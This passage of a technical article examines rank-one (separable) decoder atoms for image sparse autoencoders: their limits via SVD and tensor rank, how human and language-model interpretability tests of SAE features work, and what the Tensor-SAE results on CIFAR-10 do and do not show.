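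M = σ₁ p₁ ∘ q₁ + σ₂ p₂ ∘ q₂ + …,

where the p vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the q vectors. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive. The image's energy, the sum of its squared entries, equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …. By a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936, the first R terms of this sum are the best possible approximation of rank R. The best single atom therefore captures σ₁² divided by the total energy, and an exact copy takes as many atoms as there are terms. An image in one colour behaves in the same way, since the colour is just an extra factor.

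A diagonal line one pixel wide in a 32×32 image, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has 32 singular values, all equal to 1. The best atom therefore captures 1/32 of the energy, and an exact copy needs 32 atoms. The best atom need not look like a line, since a single bright pixel on the diagonal captures as much energy as a faint grey square that covers the whole image with the value 1/32. Widening the line to three pixels raises the best atom's share to 9.5%, but an exact copy still needs 31 atoms.

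The same calculation gives these figures for other patterns:

| Pattern on a 32 × 32 grid | Energy in the best single atom | Atoms for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar or soft round blob | 100% | 1 |
| Hard-edged disc, 24 pixels wide | 89% | 8 |
| Soft streak at 45°, twice as long as it is wide | 89% | 32 |
| Soft streak at 45°, five times as long as it is wide | 56% | 32 |
| Striped grating in a round window, tilted by 20° | 62% | 2 |
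| The same grating, tilted by 45° | 50% | 2 |
| Diagonal line, three pixels wide | 9.5% | 31 |
| Diagonal line, one pixel wide | 3.1% | 32 |

A rank-one atom loses little of the energy in compact filled shapes but most of the energy in long, thin, slanted ones. Making the one-pixel-wide line horizontal would reduce the number of atoms needed to draw it from 32 to one, although a person would find the line equally simple either way. Rank measures how well a shape lines up with the pixel grid, which is only loosely related to how complicated the shape looks.

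The grating in the table has stripes 8 pixels apart, and they fade out under a round Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 4.5 pixels. At 45° the stripes follow cos(kx + ky), where k sets their spacing, and

cos(kx + ky) = cos kx × cos ky − sin kx × sin ky.

The window is also a function of x times a function of y, so each term on the right is a rank-one pattern. The two terms have almost equal energy, so one atom captures only about half of the total.

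The first term, the best single atom here, is a chequered pattern of soft light and dark spots. It equals half the sum of the grating and its mirror image, which slants the other way, so it matches both equally well. Someone who saw only this atom could not tell which slant it was helping to draw. The slant depends on the second atom, sin kx × sin ky, which is subtracted for one slant and added for the other. If latents cannot be negative, the dictionary needs two versions of the second atom, one for each sign.

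Colour also limits what one atom can draw. A flag with equal vertical stripes of blue, white and red contains three independent colours, so it needs three atoms. The best single atom captures 75% of the flag's energy, but it is pale mauve all over and brightest in the middle, with no blue or red stripe. Negative values allow a partial exception. With u = (1, −1, 0), a single atom can make the left of the image redder and less green and the right greener and less red.

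### Simple atoms and crowded codes

An SAE with free atoms can represent a diagonal line that recurs in the data with one latent, and a person can recognize the line by looking at that latent's atom. A rank-one decoder might spread the line over 32 latents, each with a single dot as its atom. These atoms are as simple as possible, but no single latent represents the line. A person has to notice that the 32 latents are active together, and has to edit all of them to remove the line.

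Individual latents may also become harder to label. A dot in the upper left corner could help build a diagonal line, the edge of a disc or part of a face. The images that activate its latent would then share little except brightness at that spot.

Enlarging the dictionary does not remove this limit, because a rank-one decoder with k active latents adds at most k rank-one patterns to its offset. If k = 8 and the offset is zero, the SAE captures at most a quarter (8/32) of the thin diagonal line's energy.

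A similar limit applies to every photograph. Placing the three colour channels side by side turns the image into a table with 32 rows and 96 columns, and each rank-one atom becomes a rank-one table. Once the offset has been subtracted, the singular values after the k-th give a lower bound on the squared error. Researchers could calculate this bound for a whole data set before training, but a trained SAE will usually have a larger error because its atoms are shared across all the images. Ajay Shastry and colleagues accept some loss of pixel accuracy in Tensor-SAE in exchange for rank-one atoms.

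*Sparse Image Coding using a 3D Non-negative Tensor Factorization* (Hazan, Polak and Shashua, 2005) compared two factorisations on all 256 poses of Donoho and Stodden's four-limbed figure. The images contain 17 parts in all, a fixed torso and 16 limb positions. NMF with 17 free patterns separated the limbs, but a ghost of the torso appeared in every pattern. A factorisation into non-negative rank-one patterns separated all 17 parts, but it needed 50 patterns because the slanted limbs do not have rank one. To make their illustration clear, the researchers added together the patterns for each limb.

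Hazan and colleagues did something similar with 2,429 small photographs of faces. The rank-one patterns were sharper and more localised than those from NMF, and summing the patterns from the same region made it clearer which parts of the face they represented, such as eyes and cheeks. The readable unit in these images was therefore often a group of rank-one patterns. They judged readability by eye, but they also measured how well a classifier could use the patterns to distinguish faces from other images. A linear classifier reached 91.9% accuracy with 50 rank-one patterns and 91.6% with 50 NMF patterns, so the rank-one constraint had not removed the information that the classifier needed.

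### Atoms of higher rank

If several rank-one patterns always belong together, a designer can put them in the same atom. A rank-R atom is the sum of R products,

A = u¹ ∘ v¹ ∘ w¹ + … + u^R ∘ v^R ∘ w^R,

and a single latent switches on all of them in fixed proportions. With R = 2, one atom can represent the 45° grating exactly, and its latent no longer has to respond to the mirror image. The complexity moves from the code back into the atom.

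Storing a rank-R array of size N × P × Q takes R(N + P + Q) numbers (Kolda, 2015), so each extra rank adds 67 here. Rank 45 takes 3,015 numbers and rank 46 takes 3,082, which is more than a free atom. The constraint therefore stops saving storage well before the rank is high enough to represent every shape. Even a shape as simple as the thin grey diagonal line needs rank 32, or 2,144 numbers.

A smaller version keeps a single colour vector and allows only the shape to have rank R, which takes 3 + 64R numbers, or 131 at rank two. Because the atom still has only one colour, it cannot represent the striped flag, but it avoids a problem with general rank-R atoms.

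That problem arises because the Eckart–Young theorem does not extend to arrays with three or more axes. A best approximation of rank one always exists. For higher ranks, as proved by de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, there may be none. Their main example is the rank-three array

X = a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₂ + a₁ ∘ b₂ ∘ c₁ + a₂ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁,

in which a₁ and a₂ are not multiples of each other, and the same holds for the b and c vectors. Two products can come as close to it as anyone likes:

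Y = α (a₁ + a₂/α) ∘ (b₁ + b₂/α) ∘ (c₁ + c₂/α) − α a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁.

For large α, the error is roughly proportional to 1/α, so Y gets closer to X as α grows but never reaches it. At α = 1,000, Y consists of two enormous, nearly identical patterns with opposite signs, which mostly cancel and leave the shape of interest. The atom as a whole could look reasonable, but inspecting its two parts separately would reveal almost nothing about it. De Silva and Lim also show that a randomly chosen array has a positive chance of lacking a best rank-two approximation. Penalising large vectors during training would keep the parts from growing without limit.

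A designer also can't build a good atom simply by fitting one product at a time. Kolda and Bader cite a case in which the best rank-one approximation is not part of the best rank-two approximation, so all the products have to be fitted at the same time.

With one fixed colour, the shape is an ordinary matrix and the Eckart–Young theorem applies again. The shape can still be split into parts in more than one way, as with the 2 × 2 diagonal image in the previous section. The SVD selects one set of parts by requiring them to be orthogonal, but people may not find those parts natural. A rank-R atom is therefore best viewed whole, which loses some of the appeal of describing an atom by one colour, one row profile and one column profile.

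### What free atoms learn from photographs

The tilted grating matters because it resembles the oriented patterns that sparse coding learns from photographs when its atoms are unrestricted. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to similar patterns. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, note that each of these cells is selective for a small region and a limited range of stripe widths. In a second paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) describe the cells' light and dark regions as elongated along a particular direction and give a typical bandwidth of one to two octaves, where an octave is a doubling of the stripe frequency.

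The grating in the table has a bandwidth of one octave. At two octaves, fewer stripes fit under the window, and the best rank-one atom captures between 50% and 64% of a 45° grating, depending on where the stripes fall. For the one-octave grating, even a small tilt reduces the share captured, to 84% at 10° and 62% at 20°. A rank-one decoder can reproduce the vertical and horizontal gratings exactly but needs several atoms for each tilted one. If a decoder trained on photographs would otherwise tend to learn oriented atoms, the rank-one constraint rules out many of them.

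Image-processing researchers faced a version of this trade-off long before SAEs. According to *Robust Kronecker-Decomposable Component Analysis for Low-Rank Modeling* (2017), separable dictionaries became less popular as researchers turned to larger, non-orthogonal dictionaries that handle geometric changes better. Interest in separable dictionaries returned with very high-dimensional signals, such as certain brain scans, for which unconstrained dictionaries require too much computation.

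*Learning Separable Filters* (Rigamonti, Sironi and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct comparison. It tested two ways to speed up filters, which are small patterns that a program slides across an image to find matches. At each position, a free filter of 21 × 21 pixels takes 441 multiplications and a separable one takes 42. The first method added a penalty during training that pushed every filter towards rank one. The second learned free filters first, then approximated each one as a weighted sum of separable filters from a smaller, shared set.

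When the task was to find thin structures such as blood vessels in medical images, the first method lost accuracy, while the second closely matched the free filters. In a denoising test on one standard test picture, 256 free filters scored 30.88 decibels, where higher is better. Replacing each filter with its best rank-one approximation lowered the score to 30.23. Mixtures of 36 shared separable filters scored 30.77, and with 64 there was no loss.

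These results suggest that separable patterns work well when combined to build filters, but poorly when each one replaces a whole filter. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, because Rigamonti and colleagues measured accuracy and speed. Their filters also slide across the image, while an atom in Tensor-SAE has a fixed position. Still, an SAE could use the same scheme by making each atom a mixture of shared rank-one patterns. A slanted shape would then need only one latent, but a person could no longer read an atom from three short vectors.

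*Learning Mixtures of Separable Dictionaries for Tensor Data* (2019) limits how complicated the mixtures can become by representing a dictionary as the sum of a few separable dictionaries. If there are R of them, every atom has rank R or less. In the earlier example of 256 atoms on 8 × 8 patches, each separable dictionary takes 256 numbers, so a mixture of four takes 1,024, compared with 16,384 for free atoms. The paper gives conditions under which training can recover the true dictionary from a sufficiently close starting point, and shows how the amount of data required depends on R. Raising R makes the atoms less constrained, but a designer who wants readable features would still have to test with people to choose its value.

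## How is a person's understanding of a feature measured, and what have the tests found?

A rank-one atom is simple by construction, but whether people understand its latent any better has to be tested. The tests that take the least effort use only the SAE's weights. Others compare latents with existing human labels for images, or use a language model in place of a human reader. In the most demanding tests, people do something that should be hard without understanding the feature, such as pointing to it in a new image. In one large test of this kind, covering six models, participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2 but were worst at locating them.

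### Measures taken from the weights

Entropy measures how widely a pattern is spread. For an image atom, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the square of one entry divided by the sum of all the squares. The entropy of a 32 × 32 atom ranges from 0 bits for a single bright pixel to 10 bits for a flat patch. Ajay Shastry and colleagues use an entropy measure for Tensor-SAE.

Low entropy is a fair definition of a concentrated atom, but entropy doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. Thirty-two pixels have an entropy of 5 bits whether they form a horizontal bar, form a diagonal line or are scattered at random. Counting near-zero entries, a common measure of sparsity, doesn't distinguish these patterns either.

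Other measures describe the whole SAE, such as the share of latents that are active or the similarity between atoms. Researchers usually want few active latents and atoms that point in different directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measures agree across 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and photo collection. SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have atoms that were more similar to each other. Neither property correlated strongly with either of two scores meant to capture interpretability, and those two scores did not correlate with each other.

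Some of these SAEs were unusually dense, though. About half of all latents were active in the ReLU SAEs and a fifth in the TopK ones, compared with 65 out of 25,000 in Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example. The measures might agree better among sparser SAEs.

### Agreement with labelled concepts

Some photograph collections come with labels for properties such as "striped belly". A researcher can check whether a latent fires on the photographs with a given label and on no others. Suppose that 20 out of 100 photographs have the label, and a latent fires on 10 of them and on 2 others. Its F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), which is 20/(20 + 10 + 2) = 0.63. If a second latent fires on 8 of the 10 labelled photographs that the first missed and on 2 more unlabelled ones, the pair scores 36/(36 + 2 + 4) = 0.86.

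In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched each label with up to three latents in this way and found that the groups scored higher than single latents for every type of SAE they trained. With a rank-one decoder, a group score would partly hide the drawback of spreading one shape over many latents.

A larger dictionary also contains more latents that match a label by accident. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Comparing dictionaries of rank-one and free atoms with the same total number of weights would need the same correction, because the rank-one dictionary would have more latents.

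A latent that matches "umbrella" well may actually respond to wet streets, because the two often appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In some pairs a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, and in others an object disappears from a scene. When the breast changes, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The edit score rises with the share of pairs in which the matched latents respond as they should.

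Both the matching score and the edit score dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. But the two scores did not always change in the same direction as dictionary size increased. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, while the edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

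As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, labels for whole images also can't show whether a latent fires on the named object or on its surroundings. The paper's experiments on spatial structure in SAEs therefore use photographs in which every pixel has a label. Pixel labels still cover only what someone thought to label, so a latent for an unlabelled property scores badly, however clear it is to a person.

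### A language model as the reader

In a common automated test, one language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they share. A second model gets the description and a set of new texts, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Researchers have used language models in a similar way to evaluate crosscoders.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much one can conclude from a high score. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and, for comparison, others with restricted decoders. In one version, the atoms were fixed random directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

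The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw 100 texts for each latent, half of which activated it. With one popular sparsity rule, the judge classified 90% of the texts correctly for ordinary SAEs and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

The soft-frozen atoms weren't entirely random. An atom of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a learned part of length 0.6. More importantly, the encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent, could learn freely. The judge reads those texts, not the atom. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

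This is a serious problem for using such a judge to compare decoders. The soft-frozen decoder has a meaningless constraint, yet it scored almost as well as a free decoder. Matching a free decoder's score on this test therefore does not show that a structured decoder's atoms are good.

Editing tests depend more directly on the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues swapped latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checked whether this changed the language model's output about the city's country but not about its other properties. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active latents, and SAEs with fully random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. Soft-frozen SAEs, whose atoms are partly random, reached 0.78, so this test could distinguish learned atoms from fully random ones but not from partly random ones.

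Artificial data allow a stricter check, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other kinds of SAE recovered almost none, though they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. They attribute TopK's success to its stronger inductive bias. The result supports the general case for constraints, but TopK constrains the code rather than the decoder.

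To let a language model judge images from text, Chiaburu and colleagues cut each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model then read the captions together with the latent's values, guessed the concept, and predicted the values for cells in other photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values. No SAE averaged more than 0.43. In a control on one SAE, shuffling the captions lowered the average from 0.35 to about zero.

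To check the language model judge against people, 16 volunteers did a similar task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. The volunteers' scores and the model's correlated at 0.62 across 14 photographs (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), and the model predicted the values better than the volunteers did for both latents. With only two latents, this is weak evidence that the model can replace people. A judge that outperforms people may also give good scores to features that people would struggle with.

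### Asking people for their opinion

The simplest test is to show people the images that most strongly activate a latent and ask whether the images make sense. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this for every layer of a vision transformer. For each layer, the researchers rated 640 displays, a mix of SAE latents and ordinary neurons, as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind they were seeing. Because their experience might have biased them, they also recruited 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated the latents much more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

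Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some latents responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Latents in early layers looked meaningless until the display included the exact patch that activated them most. For example, a small L-shaped corner is obvious in a patch but nearly invisible in a whole photograph. The way researchers display a latent can therefore change its rating, which matters when they compare decoders whose atoms are best displayed in different ways.

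*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a comparison instead. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit beside the 16 for another, and participants (71 in total) chose the set whose images looked more alike. The majority choice agreed with an automatic similarity score in 79% of cases. Agreement rose from 56% when the two units had nearly equal scores to 94% when their scores were far apart.

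This shows that the automatic score tracks what people see as similar, but not that people know what the unit responds to. Sixteen photographs of koalas look alike whether the unit detects ears, fur or tree bark. Klotz and colleagues found that the same score, averaged over all latents, differed little between trained and untrained SAEs.

### The flaw in the forced-choice task

Understanding is harder to fake when people must predict how a unit responds to new images than when they only give an opinion. In an older version of this test, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used this task in 2023 to compare nine vision models.

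Participants can get the answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak examples include corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image must be the right one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time.

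In the baseline test, participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, an older image classifier (2,480 trials, 62 people), and 53.6% of the time for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people). Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look more interpretable. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which makes ViT-B/32 look more interpretable. Baselines could also differ between two decoders, so a forced-choice comparison would need one for each.

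### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate, and applied these tasks to six vision transformers. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

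For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE with 38 active latents on image-patch activations from the last layer they studied. The dictionaries had 3,840 atoms for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models. To make the models comparable, they used the same 559 photographs for every model and took, for each photograph, the three latents that contributed most to classifying it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps of where it fires in them, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it.

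The localizability task asked participants to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. The score depends on the heatmap value at that point. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and let m be the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 × p/m for a click below the average, and
0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for a click above it.

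If 70% of the pixels have below-average activation (m = 0.7), a click on a pixel with higher activation than 94% of pixels scores 0.9, and a click on one higher than 35% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance because a spot with average activation gets that score, but random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, or 0.40 in this example. When a feature fires in a small area, m tends to be high and random clicks score lower, so the formula does not give such features an advantage.

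Participants may still do fairly well without understanding a latent, simply by clicking on the main object, because latents that matter for classification probably often fire there.

For semanticity, participants briefly described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the places where the latent fires most. It ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, computed by a language model.

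The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the about 13,400 that came from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks. The table gives median scores and average confidence, with localizability scored out of 100.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
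| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. CLIP was both one of the models tested and the scorer for plausibility, but ViT-B also beat the four on plausibility with each of six other scorers. Its lead in localizability is less certain, because the gap between ViT-B and DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 when the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method.

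Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Fel and colleagues tested their archetypal SAE on DINOv2, so readers who feel sure they understand one of that SAE's atoms have reason to be careful. A structured decoder could produce tidy-looking patterns that raise people's confidence without improving their predictions.

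Colin and colleagues also trained a second SAE for each model with a different seed. Counting only latents that reappeared in the second SAE changed a model's localizability by at most 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the largest share of such latents, 84%, and the lowest localizability. This suggests that a constraint that makes dictionaries more stable may not make them easier to interpret.

### Are compact features easier to understand?

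A model's accuracy at classifying or segmenting images did not predict how interpretable its features were. The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a latent's heatmap concentrates on few pixels. Colin and colleagues measured it with a formula by Patrik Hoyer,

H = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where h is a heatmap with n pixels, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of its values and ‖h‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a small heatmap of 14 × 14 cells, one active cell gives H = 1, 49 equally active cells give 0.54 and an even spread over all 196 gives 0. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

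A plausible explanation for these figures is that people can see what to look at when a latent fires on a small area, but with a diffuse heatmap they have to guess what the active regions have in common.

But H, like entropy, ignores how the active cells are arranged. The 49 active cells give 0.54 whether they form one square or are scattered across the image. To assess grouping, Colin and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps compress, since large uniform regions compress better than scattered dots. More compressible heatmaps tended to have better scores, but the correlation was statistically significant only for agreement. The evidence that features score better when they occupy few pixels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score better when they occupy a single compact region.

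Six models are also too few to isolate a cause. The interpretable models tended to group things as people do at a coarse level, such as judging a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, and this tendency had a correlation of about 0.85 with the three scores. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of locality. The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is suggestive, because DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features and its localizability is almost 9 points higher, but the two models also differ in other ways.

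The support for structured decoders is indirect because all six SAEs had free atoms. Locality also concerns the regions of an image that make a latent fire. The decoder can use the same atom at every patch, so restricting the atom's form would not by itself make the latent fire in a smaller area.

In an SAE trained on pixels, an atom has a position and an extent, but a rank-one atom need not be compact. For example, a pattern of horizontal stripes across the whole image is rank-one. If locality is what helps people, the evidence would support a penalty on an atom's spread more directly than a limit on its rank.

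Even where a latent fires can be misleading. Each layer of a vision transformer mixes information from across the image, so a patch can activate a latent because of something elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the patches that cause CLIP's latents to fire and found that they often differ from the patches where the latents fire. One latent seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. The heatmaps of Colin and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they are made by hiding random parts of the image and recording the effect on the latent.

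### A human test that varied the constraint

None of these tests with people changed the decoder's structure. Colin and colleagues compared models, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared latents with neurons, and Chiaburu and colleagues showed volunteers two latents from a single SAE. Klotz and colleagues varied the sparsity rule, the training loss and the dictionary size, but did not recruit people. Korznikov and colleagues constrained the decoder, but only towards random directions, and they used a language model as the judge.

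The closest thing to a human test of structure predates SAEs for vision models. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) split the activations of image classifiers into patterns in three ways. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows patterns only to add together. Principal component analysis (PCA) lets patterns cancel each other but requires them to be at right angles. Clustering assigns each position in an image to exactly one pattern.

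Each participant saw photographs with one region highlighted and picked which of five candidate concepts matched that region. The five concepts came from the same class of object, and each was illustrated by five example images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 157 participants were split at random into nine groups, one for each method in each of three settings, and answered 15 test questions. Their average accuracy was as follows.

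| Classifier and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in every setting (p < 0.001), but it beat clustering by a statistically significant margin only with Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, but this probably raised PCA's scores most, since they were closest to chance.

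PCA was nevertheless the best of the three at preserving the classifier's predictions, with NMF close behind and clustering last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NMF's constraint suits the data because the activations in these classifiers are never negative. PCA directions can point towards negative values that correspond to nothing in the network. Their study is the best evidence from human tests that a well-matched constraint makes patterns easier to recognise with a modest loss of accuracy. The later *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also favours NMF, citing its own human studies, and reports that NMF and clustering gave more stable patterns than PCA.

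People's confidence was again an unreliable guide to their accuracy. In the first setting, the PCA group was right 37.8% of the time but reported an average confidence of 78%, about the same as the NMF group's. People's one- or two-word descriptions of the concepts differed significantly between methods only for the birds, where those who saw NMF or clustering agreed with each other more than those who saw PCA did.

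This result is only indirect evidence about structured decoders. NMF restricts both the code and the patterns, so the experiment can't show which restriction helped. The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage, because a PCA pattern can be present in a negative amount but participants saw only images with high positive scores. Non-negativity also doesn't require a pattern to have a simple shape or to separate into colour and position. The experiment shows that the choice of constraint can make a large difference to people's understanding, but not whether the rank-one constraint is a good choice.

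## What did the Tensor-SAE experiment on small images show?

The most direct case for rank-one atoms is Tensor-SAE, which Ajay Shastry and colleagues presented in April 2026 at GRaM, an ICLR workshop on geometry in machine learning. They report that its atoms are simple and that edits to its latents have predictable effects. But the decoder's form guarantees much of this, so these results are weaker evidence for the benefits of rank-one structure than they seem. The abstract mentions no test of whether people understand the features.

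### The model and the two baselines

The input is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels that show ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks. An encoder turns each photograph into a list of latents. The decoder then combines rank-one atoms, which in the standard form means computing

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ (uᵢ ∘ vᵢ ∘ wᵢ),

where uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are the atom's colour, row and column vectors. Training adjusts all three, and a light sparsity penalty discourages the model from using many latents at once. The abstract does not specify the encoder, the number of latents, the formula for the penalty or how many latents are typically active.

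Ajay Shastry and colleagues compare Tensor-SAE with a dense SAE, whose atoms are unconstrained, and a convolutional autoencoder, which builds an image by sliding small learned filters across it. All three models are about the same size. The dense SAE is the more useful baseline because it could, in principle, differ from Tensor-SAE only in the form of its atoms. A convolutional autoencoder also reuses its filters across the image, usually has several nonlinear layers and need not have a sparse code, so any of these could explain a difference in results.

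The abstract lists five results for Tensor-SAE:

1. Its atoms have low spatial entropy and clean colour factors.
2. Edits to its latents have linearly predictable effects (R² ≈ 0.93), which makes controlled colour edits possible.
3. It reconstructs images more efficiently per parameter and per FLOP (a single arithmetic operation).
4. Its latents are consistently sparse.
5. The strength of interventions becomes stable during training.

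Only the result about edits is quantified. Ajay Shastry and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-one constraint reduces pixel accuracy, but they do not say by how much in the abstract.

### How much of the atoms' simplicity comes from training?

Every rank-one atom has exactly one colour vector, including an atom made of random numbers. If "clean" means that each atom has a single colour, the result is true before training starts.

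It would be useful to know the corresponding figure for the dense SAE. To calculate it, one could arrange each free atom as a table with 3 rows, one per colour channel, and 1,024 columns, one per pixel, and measure the share of the atom's energy that the best single colour captures. For random numbers, this share is just over a third. It would probably be much higher for free atoms trained on photographs, because the red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. If the share were 95%, for example, the rank-one constraint would have changed the colours very little.

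"Clean" could also mean that the colour vectors converged to a few recognisable colours. That would be a real finding, because the form of the atoms allows any mixture of red, green and blue.

Low spatial entropy is not guaranteed in the same way, because a flat patch covering the whole image is rank-one and has the highest entropy possible. But the rank-one form does lower entropy even without training. If the energy at each pixel is the sum of its squared values over the three colours, a rank-one atom whose three vectors contain random numbers from a normal distribution has an average entropy of about 8.0 bits. A free atom filled with random numbers averages about 9.6 bits, close to the maximum of 10. The rank-one atom has lower entropy because its rows and columns are each scaled as a whole, which concentrates the energy where strong rows and columns cross. To show that training on photographs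 produced compact atoms, Tensor-SAE would therefore need to have lower entropy than an untrained rank-one decoder as well as the dense SAE.

An edit with very low entropy may still change pixels that are far apart. For example, a rank-one atom with four equally bright pixels at the corners of a large rectangle has an entropy of only 2 bits.

### What could an R² of 0.93 measure?

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted straight line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

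In any decoder that adds up fixed atoms, raising a latent by Δ changes the image by Δ times its atom, so any weighted sum of pixel values, such as the average redness of a region, changes in proportion to Δ. The R² for that latent is therefore 1 whether the atoms are rank-one or free, trained or untrained. Tensor-SAE should have scored 1, and it is unclear why it scored only 0.93.

One possible reason is that pixel values have a limited range. Suppose a pixel's red value starts at 0.4, the edits are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the program caps values at 1. The red value rises steadily until the edit reaches 0.6 and then stays flat. A straight line fitted to these points has an R² of 0.93. A decoder that smoothly squashes its output into the permitted range would have a similar effect.

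The figure could also come from fitting one line to many latents. Suppose half the latents change redness by 4 units per unit of edit and the other half by 7, with edits spread evenly on both sides of zero. A single line through all the points then has an R² of 0.93, even though each latent's effect is perfectly linear. In that case the figure would mainly reflect how similar the atoms are in strength.

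In both cases a dense SAE could do as well or better, and the abstract does not give the dense SAE's score. The convolutional autoencoder might do worse because its decoder is probably nonlinear, but this would be an advantage of linear decoders in general, not of rank-one atoms.

A more demanding test would be to feed the edited image back into the encoder and check whether the chosen latent changed by the intended amount while the others stayed the same. The decoder's form does not guarantee success, because atoms overlap and the encoder may represent the edited image with different latents. An R² of 0.93 on this test would be a substantial result, especially if the dense SAE scored lower.

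### An edit that free atoms do not offer

Rank-one atoms do have one clear advantage for editing, which is that a person can change an atom's colour without changing its shape. Replacing the colour vector u with another vector u′ changes the image by

z (u′ − u) ∘ v ∘ w.

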